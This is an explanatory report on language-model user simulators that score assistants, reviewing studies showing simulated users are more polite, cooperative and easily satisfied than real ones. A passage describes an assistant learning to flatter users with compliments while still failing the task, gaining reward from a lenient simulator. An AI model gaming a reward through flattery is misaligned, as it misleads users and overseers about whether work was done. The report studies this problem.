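# Inflated satisfaction and excess agreeableness in language-model user simulators

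## What is a simulated user, and how does its satisfaction become a reward?

A user simulator is a language model that writes the user's side of a conversation with an AI assistant. Developers use simulators to test assistants and, increasingly, to train them, because training takes a great many conversations and real people are slow, costly and unlikely to put up with a half-trained system. If the simulator also gives a satisfaction score, that score can serve as the reward, the number that training tries to increase. Training then moves the assistant towards whatever satisfies simulated users. This is sensible as long as simulated satisfaction tracks real satisfaction. Researchers doubted that it does even before large language models were used as simulators, because simulated users tend to be more cooperative than people.

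*A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the task as predicting how probable each possible next utterance is, given the conversation so far and some context about a participant (demographics, knowledge, personal history). A developer can get these predictions by prompting an existing model or by training one on records of real users.

A language model is first trained to continue text plausibly. Instruction tuning then trains it on requests paired with good answers, so that it responds helpfully to what people ask. A role-playing simulator is an instruction-tuned model prompted to act as a user instead of an assistant. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) calls this the most common approach and reproduces a typical prompt. The prompt tells the model to play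 a human, stay vague at first and let the assistant ask questions, make occasional mistakes, and keep to the goal. Before each message, the model also writes a private thought, and the first thing it is told to consider is whether the assistant has already delivered a satisfactory solution. If so, the model may end the chat. So even a simulator that never outputs a score has to form some estimate of satisfaction to decide when to stop.

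A trained simulator learns from messages that real users typed. Suh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 268,636 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of exchanges between people and OpenAI's chatbots. They computed the training error only on the user's words and a marker for the point where the user left. Their starting model had already been instruction-tuned, whereas Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, started from base models that had not been.

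Naous and colleagues also separate two jobs a simulator can do: writing the next user message and evaluating the assistant's last reply. Ordinary trained simulators only write messages, because the real chat logs they learn from contain no ratings. A role-playing simulator will do both if its prompt also asks for a numerical rating.

### One round of training

Naous and colleagues used a complete training loop in their experiments, with the simulator doing both jobs. They first sampled 100,000 real WildChat conversations and had a large model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, write a short description of each user's goal. Only the simulator receives this description, so the assistant has to work out what the user wants from the messages, as it would with a person.

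The conversation opens with the real user's first message. The assistant replies, then the simulator gives a rating from 1 to 5 and writes the next message. This continues until the assistant has replied three times. The average rating is the reward for the whole conversation. Eight conversations are generated from the same opening. They differ because the assistant picks its words partly at random, and some earn higher ratings than others.

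What the assistant learns from is the comparison among the eight. The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), converts each reward into a group-relative advantage:

advantage = (reward of this conversation − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

For example, if a group of four conversations has rewards of 3, 4, 4 and 5, the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is about 0.7, so the advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. The update makes the assistant's words in the last conversation more probable and its words in the first less probable, and has little effect on its words in the other two. A small penalty keeps the model from moving too far from where it started. The loop then repeats with new goals and the slightly changed assistant. Subtracting the mean leaves only the differences within a group, so the kind of error in the ratings matters as well as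 its size.

Nothing in this loop checks whether the user got what the goal described. The ratings are the only evidence the update has.

### Where the score comes from

A satisfaction score can arrive at different moments and from different models, and the two choices are independent of each other.

The simplest version is one rating at the end of the conversation. *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (2025) includes a prompt for this, in which a model reads the finished transcript and rates the user's likely satisfaction as an integer from 1 to 5. The prompt's listed considerations include whether the user probably reached the goal and whether the assistant was polite, so an assistant can presumably gain some points for politeness even when the user doesn't reach the goal.

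A rating per turn, as in the loop above, shows which reply went wrong, but averaging the ratings can hide a failed conversation. Ratings of 5, 5 and 1 average 3.7, even if the 1 is for the reply that was supposed to deliver the result and the user leaves with nothing.

Some simulators track the user's emotional state as a score and update it every turn. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for emotional support against a simulated user with a persona, a background, a goal and a hidden intention. After each reply, the simulator reasons about how the user would feel, updates an emotion score that ranges from 0 to 100, and writes the next message based on the new state. The reward is the final score divided by 100. *EIBench* (2026) tracks two scores, one for the intensity of negative emotion and one for the user's trust and willingness to engage. It scales both so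 that the starting state is 0, a successful outcome is +1 and a failed one is −1.

Wang and colleagues call their emotion rewards "verifiable" because each change follows from explicit reasoning steps about the persona and the dialogue. Those steps make a score traceable, but they don't show that a person would have given the same score. The main result, a rise from 13.3 to 79.2 on an emotional-support benchmark, has the same limit, because DeepSeek-V3 played the user both in training and in the benchmark by default.

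Finally, the number can come from an external judge, a separate model that scores the conversation without playing the user. Suh and colleagues had two judges each give the whole conversation an integer score from 0 to 10, then averaged the two scores. The judges saw the hidden goal, so they could check the replies against it. They scored the quality of the responses, which may differ from how a user feels about them.

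The little direct evidence available shows hardly any difference between using a simulator's own ratings as the reward and using those of an outside judge. Naous and colleagues trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter assistant against a role-playing simulator twice, once on the simulator's ratings and once on those of a larger judge. They then tested both versions on WildBench, a set of 1,024 tasks from real users with a checklist of requirements for each. The assistant met 28.8% of the requirements before training, 40.5% after training on the simulator's ratings and 39.8% after training on the judge's. The gap between the two trained versions is about as large as the spread between repeated test runs, and the judge made training two and a half times as expensive. These results come from one small assistant, so it would be rash to generalise. But a judge might not help much with an agreeable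 simulator, because half of the transcript it reads is the simulator's own writing, including any thanks for a bad answer.

### From task success to satisfaction

Earlier simulators rarely used satisfaction as a reward. In *Towards End-to-End Reinforcement Learning of Dialogue Agents for Information Access* (2016), the simulated user is looking for one particular entry in a database. The system earns up to 2 points depending on how high that entry ranks in its results, loses 1 point if it fails, and loses 0.1 for every turn. This reward is narrow, but it doesn't depend on how polite the user or the system is.

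Researchers added feelings to simulated users gradually. *Sentiment Adaptive End-to-End Dialog Systems* (2018) gave its simulated users a sentiment by sampling from recorded dialogues with real people. In *Towards Emotion-Aware User Simulator for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Zhang, Yin and Li (2020) objected that off-the-shelf simulators assume "an ideal and cooperative user", and that systems trained on them inevitably learn a worse strategy than they could have. This concern about agreeable simulators predates the use of ChatGPT to play customers.

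Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Simulating User Satisfaction for the Evaluation of Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, set the task of predicting both the user's satisfaction on a five-point scale and the user's next action from the dialogue so far. Their action model takes the predicted satisfaction as an input, on the grounds that satisfied and annoyed users behave differently. They left generating the user's words for future work. For data, 40 annotators, who were not the users themselves, rated 6,800 dialogues both turn by turn and overall. The ratings cluster in the middle of the scale. In the largest part of the collection, from a Chinese online shop, 45,005 of 54,517 ratings are a 3.

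In the same study, when the system failed to understand a request, about 64% of users supplied more information, about 17% switched to a human agent and 10% quit. Most users therefore kept going after a failure, and a reader who assumed they were satisfied because they sent no angry message would have misjudged many of them.

Hu, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking the Potential of User Feedback*, turned the prediction into a reward. They prompted ChatGPT with a dialogue and a candidate response, had it write a reason and a satisfaction score, and trained a smaller booking-and-reservation model to raise that score. They call ChatGPT a user simulator, but it writes no user messages, so in this report's terms it is an external judge. Its predictions were less reliable than the paper's tone suggests. With a few examples in the prompt, ChatGPT matched the human label 78% of the time on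 one of the two test collections, but they report that about 90% of the labels are 3, so a program that always answered 3 would probably have done better. Human annotators still rated the trained system's responses slightly higher, with an average satisfaction of 4.25 against 4.07 and 4.09 for two rival systems.

By 2025, the same model was writing the user's messages and scoring the conversation. The simulated user of Wang and colleagues updates its emotion and writes its reply in the same step, and Naous and colleagues go further by training simulators to write an evaluation before every message. Any tendency of the simulator to be pleasant can now affect the reward both through the messages, which steer the conversation, and through the score it gives.

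### What it means for the score to be wrong

Suppose a nurse asks an assistant to cut her cover letter to under 200 words and to keep the paragraph about her hospital work. The assistant returns 340 words, without the paragraph, and announces that the letter is ready to send. A real applicant might answer that it is still far too long and ask where the hospital went, and rate the reply 2 out of 5. A simulated applicant with the same goal answers that this is great, asks for a subject line for the email, and puts out a 4. Had the assistant done what she asked, both would have given a 5. (The dialogue and its numbers are invented.)

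| | Letter too long, paragraph missing | Letter as requested | Average | Difference between the letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real user | 2 | 5 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Simulated user | 4 | 5 | 4.5 | 1 |

Level bias is the average difference between simulated and real users, which is one rating point in this example. It can also occur in other measures, such as the share of turns that contain a complaint. The real applicant complained about one of the two letters, while the simulated applicant complained about neither.

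Sensitivity is how much the user's reaction changes when the assistant does better or worse. The real applicant's rating changes by three points between the two letters, and the simulated applicant's by only one. Level bias and low sensitivity are different faults, but they often occur together because a generous rater on a five-point scale has little room to rate better work higher. If real users gave 2 and 4 and the simulator gave 3 and 5, the simulator's level would be one point too high, but its sensitivity would be perfect. If real users gave 2 and 5 and the simulator gave 3 and 4, the averages would match, but the simulator's ratings would differ by only a third as much as the real users' ratings.

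The false satisfaction rate is the share of failed conversations after which the user is recorded as satisfied. Measuring it requires a test for failure that doesn't depend on the user's opinion, such as a word count and a search for the missing paragraph. It also requires a cut-off for "satisfied", such as a rating of 4 or more. If two of ten real applicants who receive the bad letter are pleased with it, the rate is 20%. If seven of ten simulated applicants are pleased, it is 70%. The rate for real people will rarely be zero, since some of them never count the words, so a simulator that caught every failure would be unrealistically hard to please.

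All of this can be true of an assistant that has never been trained with the simulator. The 4 for the bad letter is baseline bias, an error that exists before training changes the assistant. Exploitation may follow during training. Suppose the assistant opens some of the sampled conversations by complimenting the letter, and the simulator rates those conversations 5. Training makes the compliment more common. After enough rounds, every letter comes with the compliment and is still 340 words long, and the reward has risen because of the simulator's mistake. A developer who reads transcripts during training might notice the compliments, but baseline bias is harder to spot this way because it doesn't involve any change in the assistant's behaviour.

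The choice of simulator can affect an assistant's score even before any training. In a comparison by Suh and colleagues, with scores converted to a 100-point scale, the same judges gave the same untrained assistant 68.5 when it talked to a role-playing simulator and 60.9 when it talked to a trained one. Exploitation cannot explain the gap, because the assistant had not yet learned from either simulator. Suh and colleagues attribute the gap to the role-players' cooperativeness and warn against comparing such scores directly. The assistant's answers may also have been better with the role-player, since a cooperative user makes its job easier. Neither score comes from conversations with live users, so the gap does not measure level bias. Much of the gap seems to come from the first message, which the role-playing simulator invented and the trained one took from a real user. When the role-player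 also began with a real user's message, the assistant's score fell to 63.3, which leaves 2.4 of the original 7.6 points for everything the two simulators wrote after that.

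## How much more agreeable are simulated users than real ones?

To estimate how much more agreeable a simulator is than real users, we need to know how often real users complain. Published figures range from about one message in seven to nearly all messages. Much of that variation comes from differences in how studies define a complaint, and some of the rest comes from the kind of work people are doing.

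### How often real users complain

Naous and colleagues produced the lowest figure while preparing the training data for their simulators. They took English-language conversations from WildChat, removed toxic and duplicate ones, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro label how each follow-up message from the user reacted to the assistant's previous answer. A message counted as a critique if it contained explicit pushback, a correction or a complaint, and as praise if it contained thanks, a compliment or some other sign of satisfaction. Everything else, including follow-up questions and changes of topic, counted as neutral. Of 238,636 follow-up messages, 14.15% were critiques, 1.26% were praise and 84.59% were neutral, so real users criticized about eleven times as often as they praised. Their critiques were mainly about missing content, code that failed when they ran it, factual errors and formatting.

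A neutral reaction does not mean the user was satisfied, since most users in Sun and colleagues' data also kept going after a failure. The count misses users who give up and close the window, because they send no message.

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) used a much broader definition. Liu, Zhang and Choi labelled 109 conversations by hand and counted a message as negative feedback if it reworded an earlier request or asked for something the answer had left out, such as a label on the y-axis of a plot. In 34 randomly chosen WildChat conversations, 30 of the 34 second user messages contained feedback of some kind, as did 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. Praise was rare here too. The feedback rate in the same chat logs is therefore about 15% on a strict definition and about 90% on a broad one, although the second figure comes from very few conversations.

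The other 75 conversations came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chats from a website where people compare chatbots. Earlier researchers had picked them out because they contained feedback, so they can't show how common feedback is. Even genuine thanks from a real person can be a poor sign that the model did good work. In a larger, automatically labelled sample from the same collection, the requests that led to praise were of lower average quality than random ones. Many were attempts to get the model to break its safety rules, and the user praised it for going along.

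Liu and colleagues' results are also a reason for caution about any rate counted by a model. When they used GPT-4o-mini to detect feedback in the conversations they had labelled by hand, it found only 36% of the messages that contained any. Gemini 3.1 Pro is a far stronger model and applied a narrower definition, so its error is probably smaller, but the 14.15% figure still depends on a model's interpretation of what users meant.

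Programmers working with coding agents, which edit files and run commands on their own, complain far more than people in WildChat. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with these agents from open-source developers. The developers pushed back in 45.7% of their turns, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure, and interrupted it in another 4.5%. A language model assigned the pushback labels, after the researchers tested several models against human labels.

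Despite all this pushback, a model that rated each session's success out of 100 gave 87.5% of them at least 50, and human annotators gave a similar result for a sample of 100 sessions. The most common type of developer was what Baumann and colleagues call an expert nitpicker, who keeps the same goal throughout and corrects the agent's work in detail. Such a person may object repeatedly and still get the code they wanted. The success ratings come from outside observers, so they don't measure how the developers felt. The developers had also all chosen to log their sessions publicly, and such early adopters may be more patient or more exacting than most users.

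Simulators therefore have no single complaint rate to match. A simulator that pushed back in 14% of its turns might be realistic in a chat window but far too agreeable in a code editor. To compare simulators with people fairly, researchers need to test both in the same situation with the same measure.

### People and models playing the same customers

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared simulated users with real ones on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles customer-service requests for an airline and an online shop. Each task gives the customer a goal and some constraints, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. The agent gets a database and the company's rules. Normally a language model plays the customer.

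Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 people through Prolific, a platform for paid study participants, to play the customers. Three separate groups each went through all 165 tasks, producing 495 human conversations, so the researchers could estimate how much one group of people differs from another. Then 31 language models played the same customers. Of these, 27 were general-purpose and four had been fine-tuned to simulate users or behave more like people. The agent was always GPT-5.2. The participants also rated their conversations, but the behavioural results come only from what the customers typed.

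To get these results, a program searched the messages for particular words and patterns. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, differed from people as follows:

| Share of the customer's messages that … | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contain a polite word such as "please", "thanks" or "sorry" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| change strategy or ask for an alternative | 8.4% | 19.1% |

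Simulators also used less accusatory language than people, meaning words such as "useless" or "unacceptable".

Simulated customers often change strategy instead of confronting the agent. If the agent can't find the customer's account, for instance, the simulated customer offers an email address rather than insisting on the details already given. In one airline task that Zhou and colleagues reproduce, the agent looks up the wrong reservation. The human customer says so, and their replies eventually shorten to "No" and a repeated "Wrong reservation". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, apologises for not knowing the right number and asks the agent to help find it. It also tells the agent to add three bags to a reservation that the agent has just described as a different trip.

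In another task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. The human types only a name and postcode, runs into an authentication error, and needs eight turns to finish. The simulated customer answers in full sentences, thanks the agent, and finishes in three turns. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with the human participants, and its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

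Not every simulator differs from people in the same ways as GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues turn each pair of rates into a similarity score. The score is twice the smaller rate divided by the sum of the two, times 100, so equal rates score 100. GPT-4o's politeness scores about 48, but a simulator that was too rude by the same factor would get the same score, so the score doesn't show whether a simulator's rate is too high or too low.

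The best of the sixteen simulators in the main results averaged 60.8 on the measures of communication style, which include politeness and message length. The groups of people averaged 87.4 when compared with one another. On reactions to errors, which combine emotional language, accusations and changes of strategy, GPT-5.1 scored 88.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 87.6, compared with 93.5 for people. So some simulators were fairly close to people on the measures that seem most relevant to complaining, but not on communication style.

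In a smaller comparison on 50 of the tasks, GPT-5-mini was also more polite than people, using polite words in 44% of its messages against their 11%. Both used emotional or frustrated language in 1.3% of messages, and GPT-5-mini changed strategy less often than people did (8% against 12%). Excess politeness therefore appears in a newer model too, while the excess of strategy changes may be specific to certain models. The human participants rarely expressed frustration in words that the program could recognise, so a simulator could match them on that measure by almost never sounding frustrated.

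#### What word counts and paid participants can miss

Word lists measure politeness better than they measure satisfaction. In the airline example, the human's first objection was "No, sorry, that's the wrong reservation", which counts as polite under the study's definition because it contains "sorry". The list for changes of strategy includes "instead", which a customer may have to use just because the task is to exchange an item instead of returning it.

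The program also counted these words in all of the customer's messages, including those unrelated to a mistake by the agent. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the rates therefore can't show how customers react to a particular failure. A separate model trained to recognise formal language classed 70% of a simulator's turns as formal, compared with 52% of the participants'. This supports the finding about style, but customers can be both formal and angry.

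The human side of the comparison has problems too. The participants were paid to play customers and had not actually lost a flight or any money, so they were probably less angry than real customers would be, in which case the study understates the gap in agreeableness. They also had a reason to finish quickly, which may explain some of their very short messages. If so, the study overstates the gap in style.

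Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5 to screen the human conversations, keeping those in which the participant had followed the instructions with reasonable effort and answered the survey properly. One of the researchers also judged a sample of 51 conversations, and GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that the researcher considered acceptable. If GPT-5 tended to reject the most curt or stubborn participants, the remaining ones were more cooperative than people in general. The participants all lived in the United States, and 89% reported English as their primary language.

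### Do simulators resemble some people more than others?

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited a more varied group of participants, in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They used 18 of τ-bench's shopping tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. Before the study, they removed cues about identity and behaviour from the task instructions, so a simulator could not be polite merely because its instructions described a polite customer.

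Simulated users included polite words in 39.2% of their messages, compared with 19.9% for people, and asked questions in 18.8%, compared with 9.8%. The politeness gap is smaller than the one between GPT-4o and people in Zhou and colleagues' study, but it is in the same direction, with different participants and a different agent. Seshadri and colleagues found similar numbers of turns and words per turn for simulated and human users, so wordiness is a less reliable sign of a simulator than politeness.

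The agent's own manners changed as well. It used polite words in 52.0% of its turns with simulated users and 41.1% with people.

Seshadri and colleagues also examined 45 failed conversations with real users and 45 with simulated ones to decide who was responsible for each failure. They blamed the user alone in 62.2% of the human conversations and 40.0% of the simulated ones. People misunderstood the task or did only part of it, whereas simulated users seem to have followed their instructions more exactly. This is another form of cooperativeness that counting polite words would miss. The researchers made these judgements themselves, and the sample was small.

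In both politeness and how often they asked questions, the simulated users differed more from the human groups than those groups differed from one another, so differences among people don't account for the gap. Nigerian participants were the furthest from the simulators on questions, asking them in 4.3% of their messages compared with the simulators' 18.8%.

Simulators were better substitutes for some groups than for others. Seshadri and colleagues measured the gap between the agent's success rate with simulated users and its rate with people, averaged over six levels of task difficulty. The gap was 11.7 percentage points for White Americans who spoke Standard American English and 20.3 points for Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 18 to 34, it was 13.0 points for speakers of Standard American English, 15.6 for Kenyans, 17.6 for Nigerians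 and 18.9 for Indians. The study doesn't establish that politeness caused these differences, and the agent may have understood some varieties of English better than others. Still, a simulator that a developer has checked against one population may be considerably less realistic for another.

### Customers who could refuse

In both τ-bench studies, the customer's goal came from an instruction sheet. A participant who has to book a flight can get irritated with the agent but can't decide that she doesn't want the flight. Chen (2026) argues in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* that such studies therefore can't test whether simulators make decisions as people do. This gap is serious for a sales agent, because the outcome depends on whether the customer wants to buy.

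Chen had access to 2,790 real conversations between a Chinese matchmaking service's AI sales agent and parents looking for a partner for an adult child. Payment records confirmed that the parent paid in 793 of the conversations. Chen cut those off at the first payment so that talk about a completed purchase could not reveal the outcome.

The comparison itself works as follows:

1. Take a real conversation and stop it just before one of the customer's messages, about 30%, 60% or 90% of the way through.
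2. Give a simulator everything up to that point, along with the parent's demographic profile, and have it write the customer's next message.
3. Have another model label both the real message and the simulated one with a stage of the decision. The stages are resisting (0), exploring (1), engaging (2), considering (3) and deciding (4).
4. Subtract the real stage from the simulated one. A positive result means that the simulated customer sounds closer to buying than the real one did.
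5. Average the differences within each conversation, then compare the customers who eventually paid with those who didn't.

The real customer and the simulator respond to the same history, so pleasant early replies from the simulator can't make the later conversation easier. This is a clear advantage over the τ-bench studies, in which a cooperative customer changes the rest of the conversation.

The main test used 374 of the conversations, 193 with buyers and 181 with non-buyers, and a Claude model as the simulator. For eventual buyers, the simulated messages were on average only 0.09 of a stage too close to a purchase, and the 95% confidence interval (−0.04 to 0.22) includes zero. For eventual non-buyers, they were 0.40 of a stage too close (0.30 to 0.49). The changes in individual stages show where this came from:

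| Share of messages | Real non-buyers | Simulated non-buyers | Real buyers | Simulated buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting | 25.1% | 13.5% | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Considering | 21.9% | 40.1% | 33.7% | 46.6% |

Resistance among non-buyers fell by almost half, and deliberation nearly doubled. The share of non-buyers' messages labelled "deciding" stayed at 4.3%, so the simulator made reluctant parents sound interested without adding purchases. For example, one simulated parent asked how much the service cost where the real parent had written "Busy", and another wanted to hear more where the real parent had written "No need".

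Chen writes that the simulator reproduces buyers "almost exactly", which is true of their average but not of their behaviour as a whole. Simulated buyers were considering the purchase in 46.6% of messages, compared with 33.7% for real buyers. That increase and the small fall in resistance would by themselves raise the buyers' average by about 0.18 of a stage. The average rose by only half as much, so other simulated buyers must have partly offset the increase by sounding further from a purchase than real ones did.

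The contrast between buyers and non-buyers, which Chen treats as the main result, would appear to some extent even if the simulator were not too agreeable. Real parents know things that are missing from the conversation and profile given to the simulator, such as whether they can spare the money or whether their child has just met someone. Without that information, even a perfect simulator could not fully tell future buyers from future non-buyers, so it would make the non-buyers somewhat too keen and the buyers somewhat too reluctant.

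However, missing information can't explain the whole result, because the simulated buyers were not too reluctant on average. A perfect simulator's errors would cancel out across the full set of customers, 28% of whom paid. Weighting the errors from the main test by that share puts simulated customers about 0.3 of a stage too close to buying. This overall inflation is better evidence of agreeableness than the contrast between the groups.

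The pattern was similar when a DeepSeek model played the customer, with biases of 0.10 for buyers and 0.43 for non-buyers. When a DeepSeek model instead assigned the stages, both biases grew, to 0.20 and 0.56. The close match with buyers depends partly on which model assigns the stages, but the inflation for non-buyers appeared each time.

#### After a sales pitch

Chen also sorted 595 of the comparison points by what the agent had just done. After a pitch, 75.2% of simulated customers were considering the purchase, compared with 45.3% of real ones. After an attempt to close the sale, 10.7% of simulated customers resisted, compared with 18.9% of real ones. After a neutral question, the share considering a purchase hardly differed (4.7% of simulated customers and 3.5% of real ones).

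Chen concludes that the distortion concentrates on pressure tactics. The figures support this for deliberation but are less clear for resistance, which also fell after neutral questions, from 10.6% to 2.4%. With only 85 comparison points, that drop could be chance. A developer who tested this agent only on simulated customers would believe that a pitch gets three in four customers to consider buying, when it actually gets fewer than half.

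The weakest part of the study is the labelling, since no human checked the stages. A curt message such as "Busy" may be a refusal or may come from a parent who really is at work. If the labelling model tends to label curt messages as resistance, and simulators seldom write curtly, some of the missing resistance is only a difference in style. Using a labelling model from another company guards against biases specific to one model, but not against those that both models share. Chen also notes that parents in this setting often refuse indirectly to save face, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other countries or products.

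The paper's title is somewhat broader than what the study measured, which was how reluctant customers sounded while they were still talking. The study compared real and simulated customers only at points where the real customer had sent a message and the simulator had to write one too, so neither could leave the conversation. To compare how often people and simulators leave, a study would have to let both stop replying and count how often they do.

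## Do simulated users react to a worse assistant as people do?

A simulator's average satisfaction is weak evidence of whether an assistant could learn from it. In the example of the nurse's cover letter, a generous simulated applicant gives useful feedback if it thanks the assistant for both letters but rates the one without the hospital paragraph lower. A harsh one might complain about both letters because neither mentions a salary, which the nurse never asked for. Those complaints wouldn't help the assistant improve, even if they were exactly as frequent as those of real applicants.

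Common ways of scoring simulators can miss such faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) replayed real sessions in which people had built software such as web apps and games with an agent, using a simulator in the person's place. They then damaged the simulator in ten ways. In one, they told it to approve work despite errors or missing requirements. In another, they made a real user's dissatisfaction with the original agent a permanent trait, so the simulated user stayed critical even when a new agent met the requirements. Three scoring methods adapted from earlier studies each detected only five or six of the ten changes, and the simulators that approved broken work received higher combined scores than the undamaged ones.

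A more direct check is to make the assistant worse and see whether simulated users and people change their behaviour in the same way.

### A deliberately unhelpful shopping assistant

Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026), in *ConvApparel*, first ran this experiment on people. At Google, they paid 897 participants to shop for clothes and shoes by chatting with an AI agent, which produced 4,146 conversations. They randomly assigned about 80% of the shopping tasks to a helpful agent and 20% to an unhelpful one. They prompted the unhelpful agent to subtly misread keywords, dwell on the shopper's least important requirement, add fun facts and return to questions the shopper had already answered. They also weakened its product search.

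After each conversation, participants went back through it turn by turn and ticked boxes for how they had felt. They also answered questions about the conversation as a whole.

| | Helpful agent | Unhelpful agent |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Frustrated | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Confused | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Conversation felt natural | 0.59 | 0.49 |

Since the survey used tick boxes, these numbers are presumably the share of turns (or, for naturalness, of conversations) in which participants ticked the box. Because participants were randomly assigned, we know that the agent caused the differences, but people's reactions were fairly mild. Even with an agent designed to frustrate them, they reported frustration in only about one turn in six. Acceptance of its recommendations fell by 10.8%, which was not statistically significant. A simulator that reacted angrily to the unhelpful agent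 would therefore be unrealistic too. According to a summary by Meshi and Goldman (2026) on Google's research blog, also titled *ConvApparel*, Google had told participants that they were using an experimental prototype that might perform badly. This may have made them more forgiving.

Meshi and colleagues tested three simulators built on Google's Gemini models. The first was a role-playing simulator with a prompt stating that its emotions would probably become more negative if it made no progress, and that it could leave if it felt too annoyed. The second was also given three similar human conversations before each message. The third was fine-tuned on the human conversations. In the most demanding test, the second and third used only human conversations with the helpful agent, and then interacted with the unhelpful one.

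The researchers compared each simulator with people on eleven measures, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. It is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. With the unhelpful agent, the distances from people included these:

| | Role-playing | Shown examples | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticising an item | 0.141 | 0.050 | 0.023 |
| Rejecting a recommendation | 0.115 | 0.028 | 0.088 |
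| Accepting a recommendation | 0.201 | 0.102 | 0.015 |
| Number of turns | 0.872 | 0.649 | 0.436 |

For comparison, two random groups of real shoppers, both using the helpful agent, differed by 0.025 on criticising, 0.029 on rejecting and 0.095 on accepting. So the trained simulator was at least as close to real shoppers on criticising and accepting as the two groups were to each other. On rejecting, it was about three times as far from real shoppers as the groups were from each other, and its conversations still didn't match real ones in length.

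The statistic doesn't show whether a simulator complained too little or too much, but Meshi and Goldman report that the role-playing simulator stayed "unnaturally polite and patient" with the unhelpful agent, while the other two showed more frustration and rejected more. The role-player's distance from people on criticism was 0.065 with the helpful agent and more than doubled with the unhelpful one, as we'd expect if people criticised the unhelpful agent more and the simulator's criticism didn't increase as much.

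Some of the smaller differences are probably noise. The simulator trained on conversations with both agents matched people's behaviour with the unhelpful agent less well on eight of the eleven measures than the version trained without that agent's conversations. More relevant training data shouldn't make the match worse. The paper's text also says that showing examples worked better than fine-tuning on eight of the measures, but its table shows fine-tuning ahead on eight.

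None of the simulators rated its own satisfaction or frustration, so a language model estimated both from the transcripts. When Meshi and colleagues checked this judge on the human conversations, it correctly rated the helpful agent as more satisfying and less frustrating, but it exaggerated the gap. Its estimates correlated only weakly with the shoppers' own reports, with a rank correlation of about 0.17 for both feelings (1 means perfect agreement). Human outsiders who read the transcripts did no better, and the judge agreed much more with them, at 0.58 for satisfaction and 0.49 for frustration. The experiment is therefore good evidence that some simulators sound more frustrated when people do, but it didn't test whether a simulator's own satisfaction score would fall by the right amount.

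#### Overreacting to an unfamiliar assistant

A trained simulator can also react more negatively than people do. In a follow-up with ten new shopping assistants, *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) tested simulators on assistants that were missing from their training data. With one extremely terse assistant, a common type of trained simulator showed negative sentiment at a rate of 26.8%, compared with 11.9% for people.

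Tennenholtz and colleagues trace this to a description of the user that many trained simulators receive. An annotating model writes the description after reading the whole conversation. That description may present the user as easily frustrated when in fact the original assistant gave poor answers. The simulator then learns to act frustrated whenever it gets that description, even if the new assistant does well.

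The same mechanism can hide an improvement. In their worked example, one product satisfies 80% of customers and another satisfies 20%. The old assistant recommends each product half the time, so the simulator learns that half of all conversations succeed. A new assistant that always recommends the better product would succeed with 80% of real customers, but its simulated success rate stays at 50%. The fine-tuned shopper in the first ConvApparel study learned from the conversation alone, without such a description, which may be why it adapted better.

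### Agreeable on average but still responsive

An agreeable simulator can still react to a worse assistant about as strongly as people do. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four versions of an assistant about subjects including their values and controversial issues. GPT-4o then played each person, using a profile they had written about themselves. A language model scored both sides of the conversations for sycophancy on a scale from 1 to 10. For users, sycophancy meant excessive praise and unwarranted agreement.

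Real users scored 1.18 on average and simulated users 3.41. Yet when the assistant's sycophancy rose by one point, the user's score in the next turn rose by 0.057 points in both groups. The results differed for relationship-seeking, which means treating the assistant as a friend and asking for its opinions. Simulated users again scored far higher (4.43 against 2.22), but only real users' scores changed reliably with the assistant's.

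The match on sycophancy may be partly a coincidence. About 90% of the human scores were the lowest possible, so the estimate for people depends on the small minority of messages that scored higher. The comparison also measures a reaction to flattery, and a simulated user could react normally to flattery while ignoring mistakes.

Kirk and colleagues also had both people and simulated users rank the four assistants. Across all conversations combined, the two groups produced the same order. But the simulator identified an individual's favourite only 32.3% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. The order in which the assistants were listed also strongly affected its rankings. It ranked the first one listed top in 44.9% of trials and the last one in 7.2%.

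### When do real and simulated users push back?

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) is the most direct challenge to the idea that simulators are too agreeable. Huang searched WildChat for replies in which the assistant explicitly challenged or endorsed a position the user had stated, then kept the real user's next message and had simulators write their own from the same point. A language model labelled each message without being told who had written it. Pushback meant doubting, disputing or rejecting what the assistant had said, or insisting on one's own position.

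The main measure is a difference between two differences:

stance effect = pushback rate after challenges − pushback rate after endorsements

stance gap = simulator's stance effect − real users' stance effect

A simulator that pushed back ten points too often in both situations would have a stance gap of zero, because the constant error cancels out. A negative gap means the simulator changes its behaviour less than people do.

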